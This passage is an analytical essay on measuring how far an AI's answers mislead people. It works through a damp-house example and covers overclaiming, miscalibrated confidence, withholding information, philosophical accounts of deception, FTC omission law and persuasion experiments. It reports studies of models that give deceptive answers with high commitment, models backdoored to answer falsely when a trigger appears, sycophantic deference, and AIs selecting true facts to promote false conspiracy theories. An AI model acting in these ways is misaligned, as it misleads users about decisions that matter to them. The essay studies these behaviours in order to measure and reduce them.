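### Careless error

Evans and colleagues place a third category, negligent falsehoods, between lies and blameless errors. They would judge these falsehoods without asking why the system made the statement.

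One measure of negligence is how much the sender's error exceeds the error the best current systems would make. Suppose those systems, given the same photographs and the same time, would reach a credence of 0.70. Their divergence from the evidence is then 0.026, which nobody could reasonably have expected the AI to avoid. The original AI's avoidable error is therefore 0.092 − 0.026 = 0.066, and the mistaken AI's is 1.337. Most evaluators would excuse the first and call the second careless, though where to draw the line between them is a matter of judgment.

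*Honesty and Its Limits* objects to a separate category because it already counts careless falsehoods as dishonest. It adds a rule of conversation called Consideration, under which speakers should not assert something if they have reason to think the listener would not rely on it given the stakes and the speaker's evidence. One of its examples is Suze, whose friend wants to know whether his music is ready to show a producer. Because she wants him to be happy, she unknowingly notices only the good parts and sincerely tells him that it is great. She knows that she tends to do this and often can't tell when she is doing it. An honest friend with that knowledge would have warned him.

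The rule works well for AI systems with well-known weaknesses, such as a tendency to agree with their users. It helps less when the speaker has no idea that anything is wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a general named Orelia tells her king that they will win a battle because her oracle predicted it. She is honest as long as she believes the king would also rely on the oracle, however unreliable it is. By the same reasoning, an AI with no sign that it misreads stains could honestly report 0.10, even if a few hours of testing would have revealed the problem. Some careless errors therefore count as honest, and a separate category for them is still useful.

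A sender may also be indifferent to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe, though he has no belief about whether it is. Michael didn't say something he believed to be false or make an honest mistake, because he had no belief either way. A language model that fills a gap with a plausible figure may likewise have no belief about whether the figure is correct. In such cases an evaluator would have to use the truth or the evidence as the benchmark, because the sender has no belief to measure from.

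English law already distinguishes between deceit, carelessness and faultless error. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. Few cases in this area have yet reached the courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarizes the Taskforce's position. Deceit involves a false statement made without belief in its truth, and the people behind a chatbot could be liable for deceit if they were reckless about whether the chatbot's statements were true. Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements. When nobody is at fault, the person who suffered the loss usually bears it, unless a contract provides otherwise.

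The taskforce looks for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the chatbot's output. This is an objection to using the sender's error as a test of negligence. An AI that its developer tested on hundreds of surveyed houses may still misjudge a stain, and an untested one may get it right by luck. A large error in one reply is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, much weaker than a large average error on houses that the developer could easily have checked.

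In one Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, although another page of the airline's website contradicted this. Moffatt didn't have to show what the chatbot believed. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the decision established that a company can be liable for negligent misrepresentation by a chatbot on its public website. The case is only a limited guide to modern systems because, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the chatbot predated generative AI and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. But the correct information was on the airline's own site, so comparing the chatbot's answer with the evidence available to the company would have exposed the error.

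Developers can fairly reply that testing will not catch every mistake, and that human advisers don't pay for errors that reasonable care would not have prevented. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) warns that if companies could disown what their chatbots say, they would have an incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI to avoid blame. That incentive would exist if companies using AI were excused for errors that a human adviser would have had to pay for. Holding companies liable for careless errors would remove most of the incentive, but the buyer would still bear the loss from a mistake that nobody could reasonably have caught.

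## When the sender is uncertain

Even an AI with a reasonable belief can mislead people by sounding surer than it is. Suppose the AI in the damp house example has its original credence of 0.60 but tells the buyer flatly that the house has damp. The buyer believes this and raises their credence from 0.30 to 0.95.

### Overclaiming

| Target | Buyer's distance before | After the flat claim | Change |
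|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, if the house has damp | 1.204 | 0.051 | −1.153 |
| The truth, if the house is dry | 0.357 | 2.996 | +2.639 |
| The AI's own belief | 0.192 | 0.556 | +0.364 |
| What the evidence supports | 0.534 | 0.140 | −0.394 |

If the house has damp, the flat claim improves the buyer's log score more than an accurate report of 0.60 would. When the benchmark is the AI's own belief, the claim misleads the buyer by 0.364 whether or not the house has damp.

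In the last row, the flat claim counts as helpful because the evidence supports more confidence than the AI had. But if this buyer had taken a candid answer at face value, they would have ended at 0.60, which is 0.092 from what the evidence supports, compared with 0.140 after the flat claim. If the evidence had supported only 0.60, the last row would match the row above it.

Averaging the truth score over many cases exposes the fault. Suppose a calibrated AI has a credence of 0.60 that each of many houses has damp, so 60 per cent of them do, and it makes the same flat claim about each. Buyers who end at a credence of 0.95 have an average log score of 0.6 × 0.051 + 0.4 × 2.996 = 1.229. They would have averaged 0.673 if they had ended at 0.60, and 0.865 if they had stayed at 0.30. The difference between 1.229 and 0.673 is 0.556, which is the buyer's distance from the AI's belief in a single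 case. An evaluator who knows only the truth needs about 20 independent houses before that difference is two standard errors above zero, while one who knows the AI's credence needs only one reply.

Overclaiming can also cost the buyers money. A buyer whose belief is 0.95 will pay up to £1,900 for a survey that prevents the £2,000 loss, but a buyer whose belief is 0.60 will pay at most £1,200. If the survey costs £1,500, buyers who believe the flat claim spend £1,500 to avoid an expected loss of £1,200.

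The flat claim is not a lie on the traditional definition, because the AI thinks it more likely true than false. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, asks instead whether the speaker expects trusting listeners to end up with a less accurate credence in the claim than they started with, and calls the expected loss of accuracy "expected epistemic damage". With the log score, the flat claim's expected damage is 0.364, so it meets Krauss's condition. For the buyer who had read the brochure and started at 0.05, the expected damage would be −0.589, because even an exaggerated warning is better than near certainty that the house is dry. It seems odd that the same exaggeration should meet the condition with only one of the buyers. Comparing each buyer with one who had adopted the AI's credence of 0.60 avoids this, because the flat claim's expected damage is then 0.556 wherever the buyer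 started.

### A receiver who knows more than the sender

Overclaiming makes a good case for measuring from the sender's belief, but that target can fail when the receiver understands the message better than the sender does. The heart patient who describes symptoms to a cardiologist is an example. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.10 that the patient has a certain condition. The patient doesn't know what the symptoms indicate, but expects the doctor to reach 0.90 after hearing them if the condition is present, and 0.02 if it isn't. (A doctor whose belief always moved the right way could afford to be surer, but these figures keep the example simple.)

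The patient and the doctor agree at first, so the divergence between them is 0. After the patient describes the symptoms, the expected divergence is:

0.1 × D(0.10, 0.90) + 0.9 × D(0.10, 0.02) = 0.1 × 1.758 + 0.9 × 0.0843 = 0.252

An honest description therefore counts as deceptive if deception means an expected move away from the sender's belief. Yet the patient expects the description to make the doctor much less surprised by the truth, with expected surprisal falling from 0.325 to 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.0202 = 0.029.

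The two calculations disagree because the step from divergence to surprise assumes that the receiver's belief is independent of which state is true. The table shows how that assumption affects the patient's expectations.

| Combination | What the patient expects | What independence implies |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present, doctor at 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Condition present, doctor at 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |
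| Condition absent, doctor at 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Condition absent, doctor at 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Under independence, the doctor would have an 18 per cent chance of being badly wrong, an outcome the patient considers impossible. The doctor's expected surprisal would then be 0.577 instead of 0.029.

The patient went to the doctor for a better opinion than their own, so agreement with the sender is the wrong aim here. A doctor whose belief stayed at 0.10 would agree with the patient but be no help. An AI that shows its photographs to a surveyor is in much the same position as the patient.

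Measuring from what the evidence supports largely solves the problem, since the symptoms are part of the patient's evidence and it is the doctor who reasons correctly from them. The evaluator also has to count what the receiver already knew. Suppose a surveyor takes a moisture reading that is four times as likely in a dry house, which lowers their probability of damp from 0.50 to 0.20. The AI then shares evidence that is four times as likely in a damp house, which correctly returns the surveyor to 0.50. An evaluator who ignored the surveyor's reading would set the target at 0.80 and find the surveyor 0.193 away from it. Starting from the surveyor's own 0.20 gives a target of 0.50 and a distance of 0.

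Another option is to measure from what the sender would believe on learning the receiver's new opinion. A patient who hears that the doctor is 90 per cent sure will probably defer to the doctor. In the damp house example, the AI has no reason to defer to the buyer, whose belief fell to 0.20 because of the AI's own reply. However, a sycophantic model might defer to anyone, which would bring its score close to zero.

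### How an AI's confidence reaches people

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the possible answers or, for short-answer questions, the probability it gave to its answer being true. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Of these, 122 read the model's usual explanations. The other 179 read versions that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its actual confidence.

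The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Measure | Model's confidence | Readers, usual wording | Readers, matched wording |
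|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the usual wording, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling the answers apart. In the paper's example, a model is 46 per cent confident in an answer and a reader is 95 per cent confident in it. That reader is 0.951 from the model's belief, even further than the buyer who heard the flat claim.

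The last column rests on weaker evidence than the others, because nobody in the experiment used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, using the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since GPT-3.5's averages over all the cut-offs they tried were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination, still better than with the usual wording. Matching the wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model.

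Showing a model's uncertainty can also lower users' confidence in their own answers, as one display method did in an exploratory analysis in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). The paper's averages are inconsistent about whether that method raised or lowered users' confidence in the AI's answers.

Strong wording is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to add a phrase of certainty or doubt to their answers in five languages. About 15 per cent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. A reader who took such phrases to mean a 99 per cent chance of being right would have an average log score of 0.699, slightly worse than the 0.693 from giving every answer a 50 per cent chance. People tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one, so "the house has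 damp" may well persuade the buyer more than "the house definitely has damp".

Models also add certainty when they pass on someone else's claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports. The expressed certainty changed in up to 75 per cent of outputs, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist wrote that lung disease possibly explained some extra space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase dropped the "possibly". Repeated paraphrasing made this worse. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty in 20 per cent of medical examples after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five. Another language model rated the certainty. Its ratings followed the average human rating more closely than a typical human rater's did, but the human raters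 agreed only weakly with one another, so some of the smaller shifts are a matter of opinion.

More hedging would help only if readers knew what the hedges meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted it, then averaged this confidence for each hedge. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set but by 0.26 on questions from other sets. A buyer who has learned what GPT-5 means by "likely" in a trivia quiz therefore can't safely assume it means the same when describing damp.

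Some weaker hedges even go with higher probabilities than stronger ones. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists an average probability of 0.71 for GPT-4o's "I think" on a set of science questions, and 0.68 for its "almost certain". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models' readings of such words with the results of 20 human studies, and found that readings of "possible" varied most. When the models converted words to numbers and back, a few did no better than chance. To convey a probability of 0.60, an AI should probably just say "60 per cent".

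### Belief and commitment

A model's confidence figure can mean how likely it thinks its answer is to be true, or how firmly it would defend the answer if challenged. *Confidently Deceptive* asks models for both on the same ten-step scale and subtracts the likelihood rating from the firmness rating to get the "belief-commitment gap". The main tests used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash.

When the researchers told these models to give false answers, the models' average reported belief in their deceptive answers was 0.05 to 0.12, but their average commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Telling Qwen to express maximum certainty raised its commitment on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed below 0.08. If a reader took that 0.85 as the chance that the answer was true, the reader's belief would be about 1.6 from the model's reported belief.

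The gap also appeared when nobody had asked for a falsehood. For Qwen and GLM, it averaged between +0.03 and +0.31 in answers that a monitor classed as deceptive, and ranged from slightly to clearly negative in the other answers. This is evidence that deceptive answers come with more commitment than belief, but it doesn't show that models overclaim when sincere.

Commitment seems to matter to readers. Given two deceptive answers to the same prompt, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78 per cent of comparisons. Other differences between the answers may explain some of this, and the study didn't measure how far anyone's credence moved. An evaluator should measure from the model's belief rather than its commitment, which is closer to a forecast of how convincing the answer will be.

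Reported belief has limits as a benchmark too. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. On average, two of these models rated their false answers about 85 per cent likely to be true. If those reports are sincere, a reader who adopted the model's belief exactly would still be badly misinformed.

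### When the AI's own confidence is badly calibrated

Suppose an AI sincerely believes that each house in a group has a 90 per cent chance of damp, when only 60 per cent of the houses have it. It tells buyers this, and they adopt its credence. Their distance from the AI's belief is 0, but their average log score is 0.984, worse than the 0.865 they would have had by staying at 0.30. If they had ended at 0.60, they would have averaged 0.673. The difference of 0.311 between 0.984 and 0.673 is all sender's error, because the AI conveyed its belief perfectly.

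Overconfidence of this kind is common. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks, but that they were underconfident on the easiest ones. The log score usually penalises underconfidence less. The penalty is 0.333 if buyers are left 60 per cent confident of damp when 95 per cent of the houses have it, and 0.556 if they are left 95 per cent confident when 60 per cent have it.

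An evaluator can correct for this by using the AI's record. If claims the AI makes with 90 per cent confidence come true 60 per cent of the time, the target should be 0.60. This is much easier than working out what the evidence supports in each case, but it is cruder, because it treats a well-founded 0.90 the same as one based on a misread photograph. It also requires past questions with known answers. If the AI knows its record, it should tell the buyer 0.60 too. If it doesn't, 0.90 is an honest answer and the developer has to make the correction.

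Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of report. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each question several times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. They trained one version of the model to give this consistency, which is close to its own confidence, as its stated confidence. They trained another to state its record, which is how often answers with that level of consistency had been correct.

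| Questions | Calibration error before training | Trained to report consistency | Trained to report record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

This is strong evidence that faithful reporting isn't enough, because the model's consistency overstated its accuracy. Both versions were about equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so the difference was in the confidence numbers they gave.

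The correction carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on all three sets of questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on a test of common misconceptions. An evaluator correcting an AI's confidence about damp should therefore use the AI's record on questions about houses.

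Training can also make a model doubt its correct answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's confidence initially averaged 0.84 for wrong answers and 0.93 for correct ones. After calibration training, its averages on five datasets ranged from 0.21 to 0.43 for wrong answers and from 0.39 to 0.70 for correct ones. The wider gap makes the confidence figures more informative, but on the hardest dataset a reader would see an average confidence of only 0.39 for correct answers.

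*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer, and less well calibrated, when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's. This should give a confidence estimate closer to the truth on average, though arguably not the confidence the model had when it first replied.

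With feedback, people can sometimes learn to make the correction themselves. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. The AI was right half the time, and participants were told the correct result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. When higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. A house buyer rarely gets this kind of practice, and may not find out about the damp for years.

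Regular users who learn to discount an AI's stated probabilities may be misled when the developer recalibrates it. Suppose they have learned that "90 per cent" means 60 per cent, and so divide the AI's stated odds by six. If a new version correctly says "60 per cent", they will still divide the odds by six and arrive at 0.20, which is 0.382 away from the stated figure they could have taken literally. Developers who recalibrate an AI should therefore tell its users that the numbers have changed.

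## Whether withholding information counts as misleading

An AI that is well calibrated and never exaggerates can still leave things out. Suppose a house has damp, and the AI tells the buyer only that one photograph shows a stain that damp might have caused. It doesn't mention the other stains, the damp next door or its own credence of 0.60. The buyer's credence that the house has damp rises from 0.30 to 0.40, but a candid answer would have raised it to 0.50.

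The reply left the buyer better informed than before, so it counts as helpful when compared with their earlier belief. But it counts as misleading when compared with the belief they would have had after a candid answer, which would have informed them better. Changing the target doesn't resolve this disagreement between the two comparisons.

| Target | Score against the earlier belief | Score against the candid answer |
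|---|---|---|
| The truth (damp) | −0.288 | +0.223 |
| The AI's own belief | −0.111 | +0.061 |
| What the evidence supports | −0.199 | +0.142 |

With the truth as the target, the two comparisons give different results only for replies that leave the buyer's credence between 0.30 and 0.50. In these cases, withholding information slows the buyer's progress towards the truth without reversing it. The original selective answer also withheld information, but it lowered the buyer's credence to 0.20, so it misled them on either comparison.

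Each comparison reflects a real effect on the buyer's decision. If a survey that would prevent the £2,000 loss costs £700, the buyer orders it when their credence is above 0.35. The partial reply raises their credence past that point, which saves them £1,300 compared with no reply. If the survey costs £900, the threshold is 0.45. The partial reply leaves them below it, so they skip the survey and lose £2,000, whereas a candid answer would have saved them £1,100.

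### Deceiving and keeping someone in the dark

Many philosophers would say that the partial reply did not deceive the buyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hiding part of a newspaper so that someone doesn't learn about a distant earthquake. The philosopher Thomas Carson calls this keeping someone in the dark, and James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, calls it keeping them ignorant. Neither counts it as deception, because the person ends up with no false belief.

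Chisholm and Feehan take a wider view, in which a person can be deceived by gaining or keeping a false belief, or by losing or failing to gain a true one. The deceiver can cause any of these four results or merely allow it, which makes eight kinds of deception. Hiding the newspaper is one kind, and saying nothing about the earthquake is another. Chisholm and Feehan don't require intention either.

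Taken literally, a definition of misleading that includes allowing someone to remain ignorant covers far too much. An AI that answers a buyer's question about damp also allows the buyer to remain ignorant of many unrelated facts. Comparing the reply with a candid answer avoids this problem because the evaluator scores only the proposition the buyer asked about.

Matching Carson and Mahon with the earlier belief as the comparison point, and Chisholm and Feehan with the candid answer, works in some cases but not others. It works for hiding the newspaper, which scores 0 against the reader's earlier belief and above 0 against what they would have learned. It fails when a buyer is rightly 90 per cent sure that a house has damp and an AI casts enough doubt to bring them down to 50 per cent. The buyer has lost a true belief without gaining a false one, which Mahon would call ignorance, yet the AI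 misled them by 0.588 compared with their earlier belief. The match also fails when an AI's reassurance keeps a buyer in a false belief they already had. Carson and Mahon both count this as deception, but it scores 0 against the earlier belief.

Carson and Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error relies on outright belief. But if a house has damp and a buyer's credence that it does is 0.40, the buyer is partly ignorant and partly wrong. Carson and Mahon are also arguing about what the word "deceive" means, so even if they are right, leaving the buyer ignorant may still be a serious failing in an adviser.

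### The firefly dispute

This disagreement is sharper over Skyrms's example of deception in nature. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

Zack M. Davis's blog post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a fictional numerical example. A firefly enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. When the first predator copies the flash, the firefly's probability for a predator drops from 1/6 to 0, and its log score becomes infinite. Both sides of the dispute agree that this predator deceives.

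Over many generations, the prey adjust to a world in which mates and predators both flash. Once they respond correctly, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. The predator's flash now raises the probability of the true state from 1/6 to 1/3, and the log score improves from 1.792 to 1.099.

Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash is no longer misleading, and so no longer deceptive. It only rules out an empty area, much as turning over the empty cup in the shell game rules out one place for the ball. Skyrms had described the flash as a half-truth, to which Godfrey-Smith replied that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". Fallis and Lewis admit that the flash seems deceptive, and they consider two ways to avoid their conclusion. One is to say that a signal can mislead without making anyone less accurate, but then turning over the empty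 cup might mislead too. The other is to say, as Chisholm and Feehan do, that deception doesn't require misleading anyone. Fallis and Lewis reject both and call the predator sneaky rather than deceptive.

Davis objects that the flash works as a lure only because mates use it. People call it a mating signal, not a signal for two-thirds mating and one-third luring prey. Following Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, he derives a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A predator exploits that meaning even when the prey already allow for the chance that the sender is a predator. Davis cares less about the word "deceptive" than about the fact that selection has shaped the predator's signalling to give the prey an inaccurate picture of the world.

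For this to be right, the flash must make an adjusted prey less accurate in some respect. A commenter on the post points one out. The flash moves the probability of a predator in the right direction, but it also raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is no mate, and this attracts the prey. The table scores the predator's flash on two different questions.

| Question scored | Log score before the flash | After the flash | Change |
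|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a mate, a predator or nothing? | 1.792 | 1.099 | −0.693 |
| Is there a mate? | 0.405 | 1.099 | +0.693 |

So Fallis and Lewis's conclusion depends on scoring the three-way question. On the question that decides whether the prey approaches, the flash misleads even an adjusted prey by as much as it helps on the other question. This is consistent with the result that well-informed receivers gain on average. Across all the areas without a mate, the prey's score on the second question still improves by 0.131, because most of those areas are empty and dark.

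Compared with a candid signal, the copied flash misleads by 1.099 on both questions, because prey that saw a flash unique to predators would know exactly what was there and score 0. But no such flash exists. A predator's only alternative is to stay dark, which would convince adjusted prey that the area was empty. On the three-way question, therefore, the flash is not deceptive even under Sobel's definition, which compares a message with the others available. This problem doesn't arise for an AI that writes English, because it could send a candid message instead.

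Another commenter's example shows that, if the benchmark is the earlier belief, even a plain lie can count as not misleading, just as an omission can. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. They know that two-thirds of witnesses point towards the object and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says that it is in the south. The seeker's credence in the south rises to 2/3, so they walk directly away from the object. But their credence in the north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be lying. The lie therefore scores −0.288 against the seeker's earlier belief and counts as helpful, though it misleads by 0.693 compared with what they would have believed if the witness had said "north".

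These examples are evidence against using the earlier belief alone as the benchmark when a question has more than two answers. They don't settle the damp house case, where the buyer has one yes/no question and the partial reply moved their belief toward the correct answer.

In a later post, *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, Davis suggests looking at what the sender's choices are adapted to do. He contrasts messages that reflect the facts relevant to a decision with messages designed to control the decision, such as a health agency advising the public against wearing masks in order to save the supply for doctors. The AI might have mentioned only one stain because the buyer asked for a single sentence, or because its developer earns commission on sales. The score is the same in both cases, but an evaluator could tell them apart by checking many replies, since an AI that is merely short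 of space should leave out good news about as often as bad.

A buyer who suspects that the AI hides bad news may correct for it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) distinguishes the "naive belief" of a receiver who assumes that the sender has disclosed everything from the belief of one who allows for concealed evidence. The rise to 0.40 is closer to a naive belief, and a more suspicious buyer might have reached 0.50 from the same reply.

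### What regulators and developers ask for

In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) says that an omission is misleading when the missing information was needed to keep a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation from being misleading. It adds that "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." Under this standard, the benchmark cannot simply be what a consumer would believe after the most helpful answer.

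But the Commission doesn't use the consumer's earlier belief either. In one case, a dealer sold nearly new cars at close to list price without saying how their previous owners had used them. The Commission found this misleading because some buyers would assume that the cars hadn't been used in a way that lowered their value. Those buyers might have assumed this before the dealer said anything, in which case the silence would score 0 against their earlier belief.

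The Commission judges an omission by whether the situation creates a false expectation that the seller fails to correct. It sometimes asks for evidence of that expectation. For example, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

On this approach, whether the partial reply is misleading depends on what a reasonable buyer would take it to cover. If they would assume the AI had mentioned everything worrying in the photographs, leaving out the other stains was misleading. If the AI had said it was describing only one photograph, the omission would probably be acceptable, even though hearing the rest would still have helped the buyer. People who ask an AI to check a house for damp probably expect a fuller account than they would from an advertisement, so the same omission is harder to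 excuse in the AI's reply.

The FTC can also object to an omission without calling it deceptive. It requires sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of performance, mainly because omitting it is unfair, since buyers had no reasonable way to protect themselves without it. A measure of misleading could likewise report harm done and help withheld as separate numbers. For the partial reply, these would be −0.288 and 0.511, which add up to the score of 0.223 against the candid answer.

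Developers' own rules are less specific about omissions. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, means that a model should give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The partial reply could meet that standard, because everything in it is true. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This gives a better reason to tell the buyer about the house next door, since they are about to make a choice that depends on it.

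Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A true but incomplete answer is often a difficult case, especially when the AI has a reason to withhold something.

One such reason is an instruction from a developer, since the Spec lets developers direct how the model works in their applications, within OpenAI's limits. Suppose an estate agent tells the AI not to discuss neighbouring properties. The best permitted answer is then that the photographs show several stains, that the AI can't discuss other houses and that the buyer should get a survey. If that answer would have left the buyer at 0.45, the partial reply misled them by 0.118 relative to it. The other 0.105 of the 0.223 is the effect of the estate agent's instruction. Splitting the score this way shows how much of the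 loss the AI could have avoided and how much the estate agent caused.

### Experiments on selective truth

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults on how much an AI can mislead people if it has to stick to the truth. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again straight afterwards. In the first three experiments, 91 per cent of the theories were false according to the researchers' automated fact-check.

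The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in the first two experiments but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| AI | Participants | False claims when arguing for the theory (%) | Rise in belief when arguing for it (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 26.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
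| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 22.8 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Telling the AI to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by over 60 per cent and barely reduced its power to argue against them. But part of that cut came from the AI not cooperating. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Including these conversations, the average change was a rise of 4.6 points, so belief must have risen by about 8 points in the others.

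Most of that rise probably came from true statements that the AI selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. This is good evidence that a selection of true statements can mislead, although the researchers treat the third experiment as exploratory, and some of the AI's claims were still false.

The researchers used each person's earlier belief as the comparison point in these experiments. They left out a group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else. Suppose a participant starts at 55, the theory is false, and we treat the ratings as credences. If the accurate AI argues for the theory and moves the participant by the average amount, it misleads them by 0.107.

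The results from people who heard the accurate AI argue against the theory give a rough estimate of what the same participant would have believed after a candid answer. Compared with that belief, the participant was misled by 0.325. The average conversation is misleading under both comparisons, but this score is three times as large because it includes the help that the participant missed. A participant who stayed at 55 would go from not misled (0) to misled (+0.218). These figures may be too high, because an AI told to argue against a theory is also one-sided and may move people further than a balanced answer would.

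The first experiment provides some further evidence that a better answer was available. After the AI had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers had also told participants that the AI might have misled them, which may account for some of the fall.

In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, a more neutral control is the group that saw random even numbers, an unbiased sample of what the rule allowed. That group found the rule more often than people whose AI had no instructions about which sequences to choose, by 23.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 13.2 to 34.0).

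Here the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. If nobody knew the rule at the start, an evaluator who looked only at participants' earlier beliefs would conclude that the uninstructed AI had helped the few who found the rule and left the rest no worse informed about it. Comparison with the control group shows that the AI's choice of examples kept nearly a quarter of participants from discovering the rule. The benchmark also matters for confidence, which rose only slightly with the uninstructed AI but fell sharply with random sequences, a difference of 62.2 points between the two changes.

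The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In a planned comparison, people whose guesses the AI confirmed found the rule less often than people whose guesses it contradicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. People whose AI was told to be enthusiastic and agreeable, with no instructions about sequences, fell between these two groups, with 11.8 per cent finding the rule.

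The AI could have stated the rule, so even giving participants random sequences fell well short of full candour. If the benchmark is what participants would have believed after being told the rule, every group in the experiment was misled, including the one that received unbiased evidence. But the participants had agreed to play a guessing game, and telling them the rule would have spoiled it.
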